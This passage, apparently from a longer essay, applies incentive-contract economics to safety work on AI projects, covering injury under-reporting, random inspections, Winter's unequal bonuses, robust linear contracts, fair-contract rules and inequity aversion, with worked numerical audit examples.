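Other evidence shows that some people do feel this temptation. ENR's *Construction Injuries Still Are Under-Reported* describes a survey of 135 plumbers and pipefitters, 27% of whom had at some point not reported an injury. Most said the injury was too small to bother with, but some feared losing a safety reward. Managers can hide injuries too. SHRM, an association of human resources professionals, recounts the conviction of a contractor's safety manager who had falsified injury records at three nuclear plants to collect more than $2.5 million in safety bonuses.

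Injury counts are unreliable even when no bonus depends on them. Kyung, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Underreporting of workers' injuries or illnesses and contributing factors*, reviewed 20 American studies and found that between 20% and 91% of workers had not reported their injuries or illnesses, depending on the job, the injury and the period. Software faults are probably easier to hide than injuries, since coworkers would notice a broken arm but may never learn that an engineer once saw a model behave strangely.

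The law may also limit what a reward can depend on. Occupational Health & Safety's *Testing a Better Recognition Tool* (2013) quotes a warning from the US workplace safety regulator that disqualifying a worker's whole group because he reported an injury could be unlawful discrimination. The warning concerns injuries to employees, so it may not apply to faults in software.

A principal that rewards low fault counts needs a separate penalty for concealment. If reporting a fault costs a party its bonus of 100, and hidden faults are discovered one time in five, the party must expect to lose at least 500 if caught. Rewarding reports avoids this problem but encourages parties to pad the count. The American Society of Safety Professionals' *Do You Need a Safety Incentive Program* warns that programmes that reward safe behaviour can deteriorate if managers care mainly about quantity or use observations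 to assign blame. Paying for each confirmed fault in proportion to its severity would reduce padding, but someone would have to check the reports.

### Rewarding safe conditions

A principal can also reward conditions that come before an accident, which safety researchers call leading indicators. It then has to decide how good those conditions must be to earn the reward. Sparer and Dennerlein's *Determining Safety Inspection Thresholds for Employee Incentives Programs on Construction Sites* addresses this question using inspection records from 65 building projects at Harvard University. Each month's score was the share of an inspector's observations that were safe, weighted by severity and type of work.

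They tried five thresholds on the records of a finished 17-month project. A threshold of 96.3%, the median score for all the university's projects, would have rewarded the whole site in 6 of the 17 months. The main contractor's own median of 93.0% would have rewarded it in 9 months, and requiring the site to beat its previous month's score would have rewarded it in 8. They also tried separate thresholds for each trade and each subcontractor. With the subcontractor thresholds, some firms would have earned the reward every month and others never.

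Sparer and Dennerlein preferred the single threshold of 96.3% because it was the same for everyone, stayed fixed and was demanding without being impossible. It also avoids a weakness of the rule based on the previous month, which lets a group earn a reward every second month by alternating bad and good months. But the exercise used past data, so it couldn't show whether workers would have behaved differently.

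Sparer, Catalano and colleagues later tested a similar scheme on four building sites and compared them with four others (*Improving safety climate through a communication and recognition program for construction*, 2016). If a site beat its threshold for the month, everyone there got lunch and a chance to win a parking pass or a petrol voucher. Workers' ratings of how seriously their site took safety improved by 1.64 points on a 50-point scale, relative to the comparison sites. Both the gain and the reward were small. The scheme also included weekly feedback, which may have mattered more than the lunch. The scheme's effect on injuries is unknown.

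An AI developer could use the same method for a measure such as the share of test machines that pass a weekly check of their isolation from the internet. It would need past scores from comparable projects, and a threshold based on last year's models may be too easy or impossible to meet for this year's. The developer should also fix the list of checks in advance, because adding easy checks raises a percentage score without making anything safer.

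### Random inspections

Inspections can motivate safety work even when the harm is too rare for ordinary pay to do so. *Contract Design With Safety Inspections* (Fallah and Jordan, 2023) models a party that receives a fixed share of the reward from its project. The party chooses how hard to work and whether to take a costly safety step. The principal inspects at random, and the party gets nothing if harm occurs or if an inspector finds that it skipped the step.

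Suppose the party expects to earn P from the project, the safety step costs k, skipping it causes harm with probability α, and the principal inspects with probability β. If the party skips the step, it gets paid only if it escapes both inspection and harm. It therefore takes the step only if

P × [1 − (1 − β)(1 − α)] ≥ k.

Without inspections, the condition is αP ≥ k. If α is 2% and the step costs 1, the party has to earn at least 50. But its pay is a share of what the project produces, so if the project is worth only 20, the party would skip the step even if it received the full amount. Fallah and Jordan prove more generally that when harm is rare enough, no share of the proceeds is enough to motivate the step without inspections. Even occasional inspections make a large difference.

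| Chance of inspection | Pay needed, if the safety step costs 1 |
|---|---|
| 0% | 50 |
| 10% | 8.5 |
| 25% | 3.8 |
| 50% | 2.0 |

The best combination depends on the cost of an inspection. If each one costs 4, the principal in this example should inspect 48% of the time and pay 2.0. If each costs 10, it should inspect 30% of the time and pay 3.2. Fallah and Jordan show that higher inspection costs never lead to more inspections or lower pay. When the safety step becomes more expensive, the party's pay never falls, but the number of inspections can rise or fall.

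They also consider a principal with many parties and few inspectors. In their case study, where the parties differ only in inspection cost, the principal concentrates on those that are cheap to inspect and may never inspect many of the others. A party can therefore gain by making itself hard to inspect. To discourage this in an AI project, the contract could require every party to keep records in a standard form and give inspectors access, or it could charge each party for its own inspections.

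The model assumes that an inspector always discovers whether the party took the safety step. This is plausible for checking whether a test machine was isolated, but not for judging how well someone searched for faults. If inspectors notice only half of all omissions, a 10% chance of inspection works like a 5% chance, and the necessary pay rises from 8.5 to 14.5. The model also gives each party its own contract. Such an inspection shows which party skipped its work, so the principal has less need to penalize the whole group.

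### Signs that a party is gaming the measure

Each of these patterns can have an innocent explanation, but a principal that sees one should look further before paying.

- Minor reports fall while serious ones don't. *Safety interventions for the prevention of accidents at work*, a systematic review, describes this pattern on farms with an insurance discount. Injury claims fell, but claims for injuries that caused at least 30 days of disability did not, which is consistent with some under-reporting.
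- Results cluster just above the threshold, or reports of faults dry up before a payment date and return soon afterwards.
- Scores rise on familiar tests or announced inspections but not on new tests or surprise visits.
- The number of completed safety tasks goes up, but the parties find no more faults and fix no more of them.
- Problems appear in records that don't affect pay. In the carpenters' survey, 15% of apprentices knew of colleagues who had used private health insurance for a work injury, and over a third of those apprentices gave fear of discipline or lost prizes as a reason. The equivalent in an AI project would be a repair in the software's history with no fault report to explain it.

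## Setting the size of the reward and dividing it

Suppose a developer's board will pay bonuses if an independent auditor passes a new model. The developer's own safety team and an outside testing contractor can each spend 1 on safety work or skip it. The model passes with probability 0.9 if both do the work, 0.6 if only one does and 0.4 if neither does. The board can see whether the model passed but not who worked, and it can't impose penalties. Both parties care only about their own pay.

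### The smallest equal bonuses

If the team works, the contractor's work raises the chance of passing from 0.6 to 0.9. The contractor therefore needs a bonus of at least 1/0.3, or 3.33, and so does the team. The two minimum bonuses total 6.67, so when both work, the board expects to pay 0.9 × 6.67 = 6.0.

But if the contractor expects the team to do nothing, its own work raises the chance only from 0.4 to 0.6. That is worth 0.67 to the contractor and costs 1, so it skips the work. The team reasons the same way. Neither party working is therefore a second equilibrium, in which the board pays 2.67 on average for no effort. Both parties would prefer the first equilibrium, where each nets 2.0 instead of 1.33. They may still not reach it, because at a bonus of exactly 3.33 the slightest doubt that the other party will work makes skipping the better choice.

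A larger bonus can make working worthwhile for the contractor even if it doubts that the team will work. If the contractor thinks the team will work with probability p, it expects its own work to add 0.2 + 0.1p to the chance of passing. A bonus of 4 is enough if p is at least one half, and a bonus of 5 is enough whatever p is. Paying each of them a bonus of 5 would therefore remove the bad equilibrium, but it would raise the expected outlay to 9.0.

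### Unequal bonuses for identical parties

The board only needs to give one party the larger bonus. If it promises the team 5, the team will work whatever it expects of the contractor. The contractor can see this from the contract, so it expects the team to work, and 3.33 is enough for it. The expected outlay is 7.5. (In practice, each bonus should be slightly higher to break the tie.)

| Bonuses | What the parties may do | Expected outlay if both work | Value of a pass needed to beat paying nothing |
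|---|---|---|---|
| 3.33 and 3.33 | Both work, or neither does | 6.0 | 12, if both work |
| 5 and 3.33 | Both work | 7.5 | 15 |
| 5 and 5 | Both work | 9.0 | 18 |

The work costs 2 in total and raises the chance of passing by 0.5, so it is worth doing whenever a pass is worth more than 4. The figures in the last column are much higher because the board has to leave the parties a surplus.

Winter (2004), in *Incentives and discrimination*, showed that the best contract may pay parties differently even when they are identical and all do the same thing. Every party needs a different bonus exactly when the project has increasing returns, meaning that each additional party that works adds more than the one before. In the audit example, the first adds 0.2 and the second adds 0.3. The board can then put the parties in any order and pay each one as if those before it will work and those after it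 won't:

bonus of the kth party = c / (p(k) − p(k−1)),

where c is the cost of the work and p(k) is the chance of passing when k parties do it. Suppose the cloud provider becomes a third identical party, and the chances are 0.3, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.9 with none, one, two and three of them at work. The bonuses are 10, 5 and 3.33, and the expected outlay is 16.5. Three bonuses of 10 would cost 27.

The case for unequal pay depends on increasing returns. If one party working alone achieved 0.7 instead of 0.6, each would need a bonus of 5 to work alongside the other, and that bonus would be more than enough to get either to work alone.

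Winter also found that negligible differences between parties can produce large differences in pay. If the contractor's work cost 1.01 instead of 1, the cheapest contract would give the team a bonus of 5 and the contractor, whose cost is slightly higher, only 3.37. That 1% difference is probably smaller than the error in anyone's estimate, so the board might do better to choose at random which party gets the larger bonus.

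The contract also works only if the contractor knows the team's bonus, so the board can't keep the inequality secret. *Exploring the Effects of Unequal and Secretive Pay*, a laboratory test of Winter's game, found that unequal pay did not reduce effort, though the participants were not engineers negotiating over safety work.

The board can pay less if the contractor sees whether the team has worked before deciding whether to work itself. With a bonus of 3.33, the contractor will work only if it has seen the team do so. The team therefore compares 0.9b − 1 from working with 0.4b from skipping, so a bonus of 2 is enough to make it work. The expected outlay falls to 4.8, less than under any of the other contracts. The board could arrange this without seeing the work itself, by giving the contractor access to the team's test records.

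### Paying a party for its effect on the others

Some safety work mainly makes other people's work more useful. A team that keeps good records of a model's behaviour may find few faults itself but help the contractor find many. Dasaratha, Golub and Shah (2026), in *Incentive Design with Spillovers*, work out how pay should reflect this. In their model, each party chooses how much effort to make, not just whether to work. These efforts determine the team's performance, which determines the probability of each result. Payments depend only on the result and can't be negative. The parties may dislike risk.

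At the best contract, every party that receives a payment satisfies

productivity × centrality × marginal value of money = the same number.

Productivity is how much a little more effort by that party improves the team's performance, with an adjustment for how quickly the party's costs rise. The marginal value of money is how much the party values one more dollar. Centrality adds the party's effect on everyone else's incentives. When a project can only pass or fail and each party's cost is half the square of its effort, the centrality of party i is

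C(i) = A(i) + the sum over j of C(j) × P′ × u(j) × G(j, i).

Here A(i) is party i's productivity, P′ is how much the chance of passing rises as performance improves, u(j) is how much party j values its bonus, and G(j, i) is how much party i's effort raises party j's productivity. The sum also includes indirect effects, since a party that works harder may encourage a second to do the same, which encourages a third. If the three-part product were larger for the team than for the contractor, the board could move a dollar of bonus from the contractor to the team and get better performance without increasing the total bonus.

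Dasaratha and colleagues illustrate this with four parties. Two are twice as productive on their own as the others, while the other two are twice as good at making colleagues' work more valuable. When these spillovers are very weak, the more productive pair should receive about 16 times as much as the other pair. The ratio is so large because each party's utility is the square root of its pay, which makes pay proportional to the fourth power of productivity. With moderate spillovers, all four should receive about the same, and with strong ones, the pair that helps colleagues more should receive much more. A principal that ignores strong spillovers can lose most of its potential profit.

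The balance condition leads to almost the opposite advice from Winter's result. If the audit example allowed any amount of effort, and the team and contractor were equally productive and did not mind risk, the condition would give them equal bonuses. Dasaratha and colleagues also find that the best contract makes pay more equal when everyone's work depends heavily on everyone else's. The results differ because Dasaratha and colleagues assume that the parties settle on the equilibrium the principal prefers, whereas Winter's principal pays extra to rule out other equilibria. A board could reasonably start with the balance condition if its safety team and contractor have worked together for years, but Winter's contract seems safer for companies that have never worked together.

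A party can also lose money by helping another. Suppose three parties are equally productive alone, and the strength of the link between any two measures how much they help each other. The link strength is 1 between parties 1 and 2, and 0.8 between parties 1 and 3. If it is 0.2 between parties 2 and 3, the balance condition gives parties 1 and 2 half the total bonus each and party 3 nothing. If that link strengthens to 0.4, party 3 becomes worth paying and party 2's share falls to 39%. Party 2 can end up worse off, although the principal never does. A contractor that expects this may be slow to make its tools work with the cloud provider's logs. The board could reduce the problem by fixing the bonuses before the parties decide how closely to cooperate.

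The effect of one party's effort on another's is probably the hardest part of the formula to measure. Small measurement errors do little harm when these spillovers are moderate. The errors matter more when a project consists of two nearly separate groups with strong spillovers inside each, because a slight error can then make the wrong group look like the better place for extra pay.

### When the principal doesn't know all the parties' options

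The board may know that the team can search carefully for faults or skip the search, but not that the team could also steer the auditor towards the safest part of the model. Dai and Toikka (2017), in *Robust Incentives for Teams*, look for contracts that hold up against such unknown actions. In their model, the parties know every action available to them, but the principal knows only some. The principal judges a contract by the worst average result it could produce, whatever those other actions are. Everyone is risk-neutral, payments can't be negative, and the parties again settle on the principal's preferred equilibrium.

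A relative contract does badly by this standard. Suppose the board pays a prize to whichever party finds more faults. Each party may be able to gain an advantage over the other without effort, such as by claiming the other's findings or refusing to share access to a test machine. If both do this, they may find no faults, and the board still pays the prize.

Dai and Toikka prove that contracts should instead align the parties' interests, so that when one party's pay goes up, everyone else's goes up in proportion. The best guarantee comes from a linear contract,

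pay of party i = a(i) × value of the result,

where a(i) is a fixed share. This holds even if the principal has good measures of each party's individual performance. Holmström's informativeness principle would tell the board to use those measures, but his result assumes that the principal knows how every possible action affects them.

When the only results are pass and fail, any bonus for passing is already linear, so the board only has to choose its size. Suppose a pass is worth V and each party receives a share a of that value. A party gains from changing its action exactly when the increase in the result's expected value exceeds the increase in the party's cost divided by a. The parties therefore have an equilibrium that maximizes expected value minus 1/a times their total cost, whatever other actions are available to them. Since both parties could choose to work, the expected value in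 that equilibrium is at least 0.9V − 2/a, and the board keeps a fraction 1 − 2a of it.

If a pass is worth 100, this guarantee is highest when each party's share is about 10.5%, which gives bonuses of 10.5 and leaves the board with at least 56 on average. With bonuses of 3.33, the same formula gives only 28. The true guarantee with those smaller bonuses is a little better, because the parties can also skip the work at no cost, so the expected value can't fall below 40. The board keeps 93% of that, or 37, still less than the 40 it could get by paying nothing. By this calculation, bonuses improve on the guarantee from paying nothing only if V exceeds 40, compared with 15 under Winter's contract. This fits Dai and Toikka's conclusion that only sufficiently profitable teams are worth forming.

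Tripling the bonus to guard against every imaginable trick is probably excessive for familiar work, where past projects have shown most of what the parties can do. It makes more sense for a new kind of model. However, the guarantee only covers the value the principal attaches to each result. If the team finds a way to pass the audit with an unsafe model, a linear bonus rewards it for doing so, whatever the share.

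### When the contract has to be fair

A company's pay policy or a customer's purchasing rules may forbid the contract with bonuses of 5 and 3.33. Such rules limit what the principal can offer, regardless of how the parties feel about unequal pay.

If the board wanted to be sure that both parties worked, an equal-pay rule would raise its outlay from 7.5 to 9.0. The rule could also leave one party with nothing. When a pass is worth between 15 and 20, the board would pay both parties if it could pay them different amounts, but under the rule it does better to offer a bonus of 5 to only one. *Equal-Pay Contracts* (2026) shows that, in the worst case across many kinds of project, the ratio of what the principal can earn without the rule to what it can earn with it grows in proportion to log n / log log n, where n is the number of parties. The ratio grows slowly but has no upper limit.

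Equal pay can still leave one person preferring another's deal. In an example from *Algorithmic Fair Contracts* (2025), a worker needs a 25% share to cover the cost of one task and a 50% share to cover the cost of another. If both tasks pay 50%, whoever gets the harder one makes no profit and envies whoever gets the easier one. If they pay 25% and 50% respectively, neither worker makes a profit or has a reason to swap.

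*Fair Team Contracts*, by Castiglioni, Chen and Li, defines a contract as fair if no party would be better off swapping bonuses with any other, after everyone reconsiders whether to work. The paper assumes that each party either works or doesn't, and that nobody minds risk. Its main results also require that a party's contribution never increases when more of the others work.

Let m(i) be the amount party i adds to the probability of success when the rest of the team works, and let P be the probability when everyone works. The smallest bonus that motivates party i is r(i) = c(i)/m(i). The cheapest fair contract for a given team has a minimum bonus,

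L = the largest value of r(i) × (1 − m(i)/P),

and pays each party either L or r(i), whichever is larger.

In the paper's two-party example, success is worth 1 and each party's work costs 0.05. The first party's work adds 0.5 to the probability of success and the second's adds 0.25. Without a fairness rule, the principal would offer them success bonuses of 0.1 and 0.2, so the party that contributes more gets the smaller bonus. If they swapped bonuses, the second party would stop working, but the first party's expected payoff after costs would still rise from 0.025 to 0.05. To remove the first party's incentive to swap, its bonus must be at least 0.2 × (1 − 0.25/0.75), or about 0.133.

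| Rule | First party's bonus | Second party's bonus | Principal's expected revenue after bonuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.100 | 0.200 | 0.525 |
| No gain from swapping | 0.133 | 0.200 | 0.500 |
| Equal pay | 0.200 | 0.200 | 0.450 |

The 25% increase in revenue mentioned in the paper's abstract is the best fair contract's gain over the best equal-pay contract, not over an unrestricted contract, in a case chosen to make the difference large. In the table, the fair contract earns 11% more than equal pay but about 5% less than the unrestricted contract. The latest version of the paper proves that the advantage over equal pay can reach 44.5% but no more.

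The formula for the minimum bonus does not apply to the audit example, because each party there contributes more when the other works, but the swap test still applies. If the parties exchanged their bonuses of 5 and 3.33, both would keep working and the contractor would gain, so the contract is unfair. Any other unequal contract that ensures both work fails the test for the same reason, so a fair contract would require the board to pay each party 5.

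### Calculating the bonus

A principal with a few parties can do the calculation in a spreadsheet.

1. Estimate what each party's safety work costs it, and the probability of a good result for every combination of parties working and not working.
2. Divide each party's cost by the amount its work adds when all the others work. This gives the smallest bonus that can motivate it.
3. Check whether some of the parties would all prefer to skip the work if they expected one another to. If so, either let them see each other's work or put them in an order and use Winter's formula, trying each order to find the cheapest. For work that varies in amount, use the balance condition to decide who gets more.
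4. Apply any fairness rule, and add a flat fee for any party that could do better elsewhere.
5. Multiply the total bonus by the probability of a good result and add any fees. Compare this outlay with the value of the improvement, and with the cost of paying fewer parties.
6. Repeat the calculation with less favourable estimates, and raise the bonuses if a plausible error would stop someone from working.

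The last step matters because the bonuses depend on differences between probabilities. In the audit example, an error of 5 percentage points in one probability can matter more than a 10% error in costs.

| Correction to the original estimates | Bonuses that make sure both work | Expected outlay |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5 and 3.33 | 7.5 |
| Each party's cost is 1.1, not 1 | 5.5 and 3.67 | 8.25 |
| Chance if both work is 0.85, not 0.9 | 5 and 4 | 7.65 |
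| Chance if one works is 0.55, not 0.6 | 6.67 and 2.86 | 8.6 |
| Chance if neither works is 0.45, not 0.4 | 6.67 and 3.33 | 9.0 |

Paying too little usually does more damage than paying too much. Suppose a pass is worth 30, and the board isn't sure whether the chance of passing with only one party working is 0.6 or 0.65. If it is 0.65, a contractor offered a bonus of 3.33 will skip the work, leaving the board 4.8 worse off on average than if it had offered 4. If it is 0.6, offering 4 wastes 0.6 on average. The board should therefore offer the contractor 4 if it thinks there is more than about a one-in-nine chance that 0.65 is right.

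The chance of passing when neither party works affects the larger bonus most. The board is unlikely to have good data on it, since few developers would skip all their safety work to measure it. The board could get a rough estimate by asking the auditor to examine an early version of the model, before either party has started its safety work. If the auditor passes that version nearly as often as the finished one, the board needs to improve the audit before offering a bonus.

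## Allowing for parties who dislike unequal pay

The bonuses so far are designed for parties that care only about their own pay. But a testing firm that fails an audit may mind more if another firm on the project collects a large bonus, and the firm that collects it may feel a little uncomfortable too. Economists call these feelings *envy* and *guilt*, and a party that has them is *inequity averse*. Envy and guilt can make safety work cheaper or more expensive to buy and change which kind of contract is best.

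### A formula for envy and guilt

The usual formula comes from Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt, who published it in 1999. If party i receives x(i) and party j receives x(j), party i's satisfaction is

U(i) = x(i) − α × max(x(j) − x(i), 0) − β × max(x(i) − x(j), 0),

where α measures envy and β measures guilt. With α = 0.5 and β = 0.25, a party that gets 6 while the other gets 10 is as satisfied as if it had 4 and nobody to compare itself with. The party that gets 10 is as satisfied as if it had 9. Fehr and Schmidt assumed from experimental evidence that envy is at least as strong as guilt. Guilt above 0.5 would be odd, because a party that was ahead would then feel better if it gave some of its money to the other.

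In a larger group, each party compares itself with everyone else. *Efficient Inequity–Averse Teams* (Li, 2007) averages the gaps, so a party that trails one of its three colleagues by 3 and matches the other two suffers as much as if it had only one colleague and trailed that colleague by 1.

Anyone who uses the formula has to decide whose pay each party compares with its own. An engineer might compare herself with the engineer at the next desk, with a contractor or with the chief executive. The user also has to decide whether parties compare pay alone or pay minus effort. If two parties each receive 5 but only one of them spent 1 on safety work, their pay is equal but their gains are 4 and 5. The examples below assume that firms dislike unequal pay as people do, which is more plausible for a ten-person testing firm than for a large cloud provider.

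### Two testing firms with separate results

Suppose a developer hires two firms to test a model, one for its answers to questions and the other for the code it writes. An auditor passes or fails each firm's part separately. A firm passes with probability 0.8 if it does the work and 0.5 if it doesn't. The work costs 1, luck affects the two parts independently, and the developer can't impose penalties. A self-interested firm would need a bonus of 3.33 for passing, as in the original one-firm example, and the developer would expect to pay it 2.67.

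Now suppose both firms have envy of 0.5 and guilt of 0.25 and compare only what the developer pays them. Consider one firm's choice when the other does the work. If it passes, it gets the bonus b, but one time in five it is the only firm to pass and feels guilt of 0.25b. Passing is therefore worth 0.95b on average. If it fails, it gets nothing, and four times in five it also watches the other firm collect the bonus, which costs it 0.5b in envy. Failing is therefore worth −0.4b. The difference is 1.35b, compared with b for a self-interested firm, so the incentive constraint becomes

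0.3 × 1.35b ≥ 1, and therefore b ≥ 2.47.

The developer now expects to pay each firm only 1.98, because the fear of being left behind supplies part of the incentive.

However, each firm is ahead in pay 16% of the time and behind 16% of the time, so it expects to lose 0.16 × (0.5 + 0.25) × 2.47, or 0.30, to guilt and envy. After subtracting this loss and the cost of the work, it is left with 0.68, compared with 1.67 for a self-interested firm.

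Paying a bonus only if both firms pass creates no inequality. Each firm's work then raises the chance of a bonus by 0.3 × 0.8, or 0.24, so the bonus must be 4.17. The developer pays it 64% of the time and expects to pay each firm 2.67, the same as it would pay self-interested firms.

The individual bonus is cheaper when the firms will accept it without a flat fee. If they could net more than 0.68 from other work, the developer has to add a fee for each firm, and its expected payment per firm becomes 1.30 plus what the firm could net elsewhere. The team bonus leaves each firm 1.67, so it needs no fee unless the firm could net more than that elsewhere. The two contracts cost the same when a firm could net about 1.37 from other work. Above that, the team bonus is cheaper because the developer doesn't have to compensate the firms for expected inequality.

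The developer can also pay one amount when both firms pass and a different amount to a firm that passes alone. The table gives the expected payment per firm.

| What each firm could net elsewhere | Individual bonus | Bonus only if both pass | Cheapest mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.98 | 2.67 | 1.50 |
| 0.68 | 1.98 | 2.67 | 1.98 |
| 1.00 | 2.30 | 2.67 | 2.20 |
| 1.37 | 2.67 | 2.67 | 2.46 |
| 1.67 | 2.96 | 2.67 | 2.67 |

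If the firms have no other work, the cheapest mixture is a relative contract. It pays 4.17 to a firm that passes alone but only 1.30 to each if both pass, and it relies on envy so heavily that the firms' net payoff is zero. Once their other work is worth more than 0.68, the developer does better to pay a firm more when both pass than when it passes alone. At 1.00, for example, it should pay 3.02 to each firm if both pass and 1.67 to a firm that passes alone. Some team pay is therefore useful at values well below the point where a pure team bonus beats an individual one.

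These figures assume that each firm expects the other to work. If a firm expects the other to do nothing, it has less reason to fear falling behind in pay, and the individual bonus of 2.47 makes its own work worth only 0.83. That is less than the work costs, so there is also an equilibrium in which neither firm works. An individual bonus for self-interested firms doesn't have this problem. To rule out the bad equilibrium with equal bonuses, the developer would have to raise the individual bonus to 2.96 or the team bonus to 6.67, for expected payments of 2.37 and 4.27 respectively. The team bonus would then be cheaper only if the firms could net about 2.9 elsewhere.

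### Choosing between a team and a relative contract

This example follows a model by Itoh (2003), in *Moral Hazard and Other-Regarding Preferences*. The model has two parties who work on separate projects, don't mind risk and can't be paid less than zero. If they are self-interested, an individual contract is as cheap as any other. If they feel even slight envy or guilt, another contract is almost always cheaper, and the principal should make each party's pay also depend on the other's result, even though that result contains no information about the party's own effort.

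Envy and guilt pull in opposite directions. Envy makes failure worse and so strengthens the incentive to work, but guilt takes some of the pleasure out of succeeding alone. If p is the chance that a working party succeeds and the parties have no better alternative, Itoh finds that a pure team contract is best when

(1 − p) × β > p × α.

In the audit example, guilt would have to be more than four times as strong as envy. If guilt is never stronger than envy, the condition can hold only when parties that do the work still fail more than half the time. That might be true of a search for a completely new way past a model's safeguards, but not of a routine check that test machines have no route to the internet.

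Even then, the saving can be small. Suppose a firm succeeds 30% of the time with effort and 10% without, and has the same envy and guilt as before. The individual bonus has an expected cost of 1.54, compared with 1.50 for the team bonus.

Team contracts do better if the parties also compare how hard they worked. Under a team bonus, a firm that skips the work gets the same pay as the other firm and saves 1, so it feels guilt of 0.25. This guilt lowers the bonus needed in the audit example from 4.17 to 3.13 and the expected payment from 2.67 to 2.00. The individual bonus costs 2.07 in expectation, slightly more than before. A relative contract is still the cheapest for firms without other work, at 1.54.

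Itoh shows that strong guilt can eliminate the problem of hidden effort. If guilt is at least as large as the chance of success without effort divided by the chance with effort, the principal can use a team bonus and pay only what the work costs. In the audit example, guilt would have to reach 0.625, which is above the plausible limit of 0.5. If skipping the work lowered the chance of passing to 0.3, guilt of 0.375 would be enough. This only helps if the firms know, or can correctly guess, who did the work. Engineers who share an office probably can, but a cloud provider may not know how carefully a testing firm searched.

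### Threatening to pay unequally

An inequity-averse party can also respond to inequality that it never experiences. *Inequity Aversion and Team Incentives* (Rey Biel, 2004) studies a principal who offers equal rewards if both parties work and very unequal ones if only one does. In the model, luck plays no role, the principal can tell who worked, and the parties count the cost of effort when they compare themselves with each other.

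For example, suppose a project is worth 10 if both testing firms work and 6 if only one does. The developer promises the entire 6 to a firm that works alone. If one firm stays idle while the other works, the idle firm gets nothing and the other nets 5, so envy lowers the idle firm's payoff by 2.5. Working without pay would lower it by only 1, so the firm prefers to work. If it expects the other firm to stay idle, working alone gives it 6 − 1 − 0.25 × 5, or 3.75, which is also better than doing nothing. Both firms therefore work, and the developer pays neither of them.

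The absurd result depends on Rey Biel's assumption that a party would be worse off outside the project, whatever the contract does to it, so the firms never leave. If each firm could leave with no gain or loss, the developer would have to pay it at least 1, the same as a self-interested firm would cost when the developer can see who worked. Rey Biel suggests a more reasonable use, in which a salary persuades people to stay and the threat of inequality applies only to a bonus for an extra task. A developer could use this for its own staff, but it would have to be sure who did the task, and staff might learn to make each other look idle.

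Li's contract punishes randomly chosen members after a shortfall, as Rasmusen's lotteries do, but it relies on members' dislike of inequality instead of their dislike of risk. It needs no budget breaker, and nobody has to know who shirked.

In the earlier example of four parties that should produce 400 together, a party that does its share receives 100 and nets 50. Suppose the losers get nothing but pay no fine. By Li's formula, the combined strength of envy and guilt has to be at least 1.05 if the contract picks one loser, 0.53 if it picks two and 0.35 if it picks three. The parties in the audit example have a combined strength of 0.75, so two losers would be enough. If the parties can afford a fine, weaker envy and guilt are enough. In Li's two-party example, the required strength falls from about 0.17 to 0.07 when each party can lose as much as its efficient share of the output.

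Li assumes every member dislikes inequality. A self-interested member of the four-party group would cut its effort from 10 to 2.5 and net 78 on average instead of 50, because the lottery doesn't lower its average pay. Like Rasmusen's lotteries, the contract would also sometimes punish firms for bad luck, and a firm that cared enough about fairness for the threat to work would probably be the first to refuse to sign.

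### Why the same feelings can make safety work dearer

Envy saves the developer money in the audit example only because a failing firm can't be paid less than zero. The developer would like to punish failure more severely, and a large payment to the other firm does that without taking money from the firm that failed. A developer that can impose penalties doesn't need this extra punishment.

Suppose it can, and the firms have no better alternative. Hiring a self-interested firm then costs 1, which covers the work. Hiring an envious and guilty firm on an individual contract costs 1.30, because the firm also wants 0.30 to compensate for the expected inequality. A team contract lowers this to 1. But it is riskier for the firm, which misses the bonus 36% of the time instead of 20%, often because of the other firm's bad luck.

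In *The Intensity of Incentives in Firms and Markets*, Bartling and von Siemens (2006) study parties who dislike risk, have no limit on their losses, and feel envy but not guilt. The paper proves that envy always raises the cost of getting more than the minimum effort when the parties' results are independent. The contract that exposes self-interested parties to the least risk also creates inequality, and any change that reduces the inequality exposes them to more risk.

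Suppose the developer has to pay v + v²/10 to give a firm satisfaction of v, so each further unit costs more. This is one way to represent a dislike of risk. With the chances from the audit example, getting the work from a self-interested firm costs 1.28 on average. For a firm with envy of 0.5 and no guilt, it costs 1.43 with an individual contract, 1.50 with a pure team contract, and about 1.39 with the cheapest mixture of the two. If a pass is worth 4.5 to the developer, the work is worth 0.3 × 4.5 = 1.35. The developer would therefore buy the work from self-interested firms but not from envious ones. It would pay the envious firms a flat amount and accept the minimum effort.

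Paying a flat amount may be a sensible way to avoid resentment, but the safety work then depends on professional pride or direct supervision. The developer could also try to keep the bonuses secret. Bartling and von Siemens doubt that this would help, because people guess what their colleagues earn and may resent the pay they imagine as much as pay they know about. Secrecy also rules out the main way to reduce the inequality, which is to link one party's pay to another's result.

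Bad luck that affects both parties complicates the choice. A relative contract filters out such luck, but it also makes pay more unequal. Bartling has studied this trade-off in a separate linear model, as he and von Siemens note. A simple calculation shows how it works. Suppose each party earns a per unit of its own measured result and k per unit of the other's. If envy and guilt are equally strong and bearing risk costs half the variance of pay, the best choice of k is

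k = −ρa + (α + β) × √((1 − ρ)/π) / σ,

as long as this doesn't exceed a. Here ρ is the correlation between the two results and σ is the standard deviation of each. The first term is the usual argument for subtracting part of the other party's result, and the second is the correction for inequality. With a = 0.8, σ = 0.5, and envy and guilt of 0.3 each, a correlation of 0.2 gives k = 0.45, so each party should share in the other's success. A correlation of 0.8 gives k = −0.34, which is a relative contract. The change comes at a correlation of about 0.56.

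Itoh finds something similar when the parties don't dislike risk. When shared luck sometimes makes both projects succeed whatever the parties do, a relative contract is best for self-interested parties. Parties with strong enough guilt should still get a team contract if the shared luck is rare.

### Comparing oneself with the principal

So far the firms have compared themselves with each other. A testing firm might instead look at what the developer keeps. Suppose a pass is worth 10 to the developer, and the firm compares its bonus with the rest of the 10. If the bonus b is less than 5, the firm is behind by 10 − 2b when it passes, while both sides have nothing when it fails. With envy of 0.5, the incentive constraint is

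b − 0.5 × (10 − 2b) ≥ 3.33, and therefore b ≥ 4.17.

The expected payment rises from 2.67 to 3.33. The same amount of envy cuts the developer's cost by about a quarter when the firms compare themselves with each other, and raises it by a quarter when a firm compares itself with the developer. Envy makes a firm unhappy about an unequal outcome in both cases, but a firm that compares itself with the developer faces that outcome when it succeeds.

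Englmaier and Wambach (2005), in *Optimal Incentive Contracts under Inequity Aversion*, derive the best contract for a party who dislikes unequal pay when the project's profit can take any value. They assume that the party's dislike of a pay gap grows faster than the gap itself. The party therefore prefers a steady gap to one that varies, much as a party that dislikes risk prefers a steady income. The principal can keep the gap steady by giving the party half of every extra dollar, with a fixed payment to or from the party to make the total acceptable.

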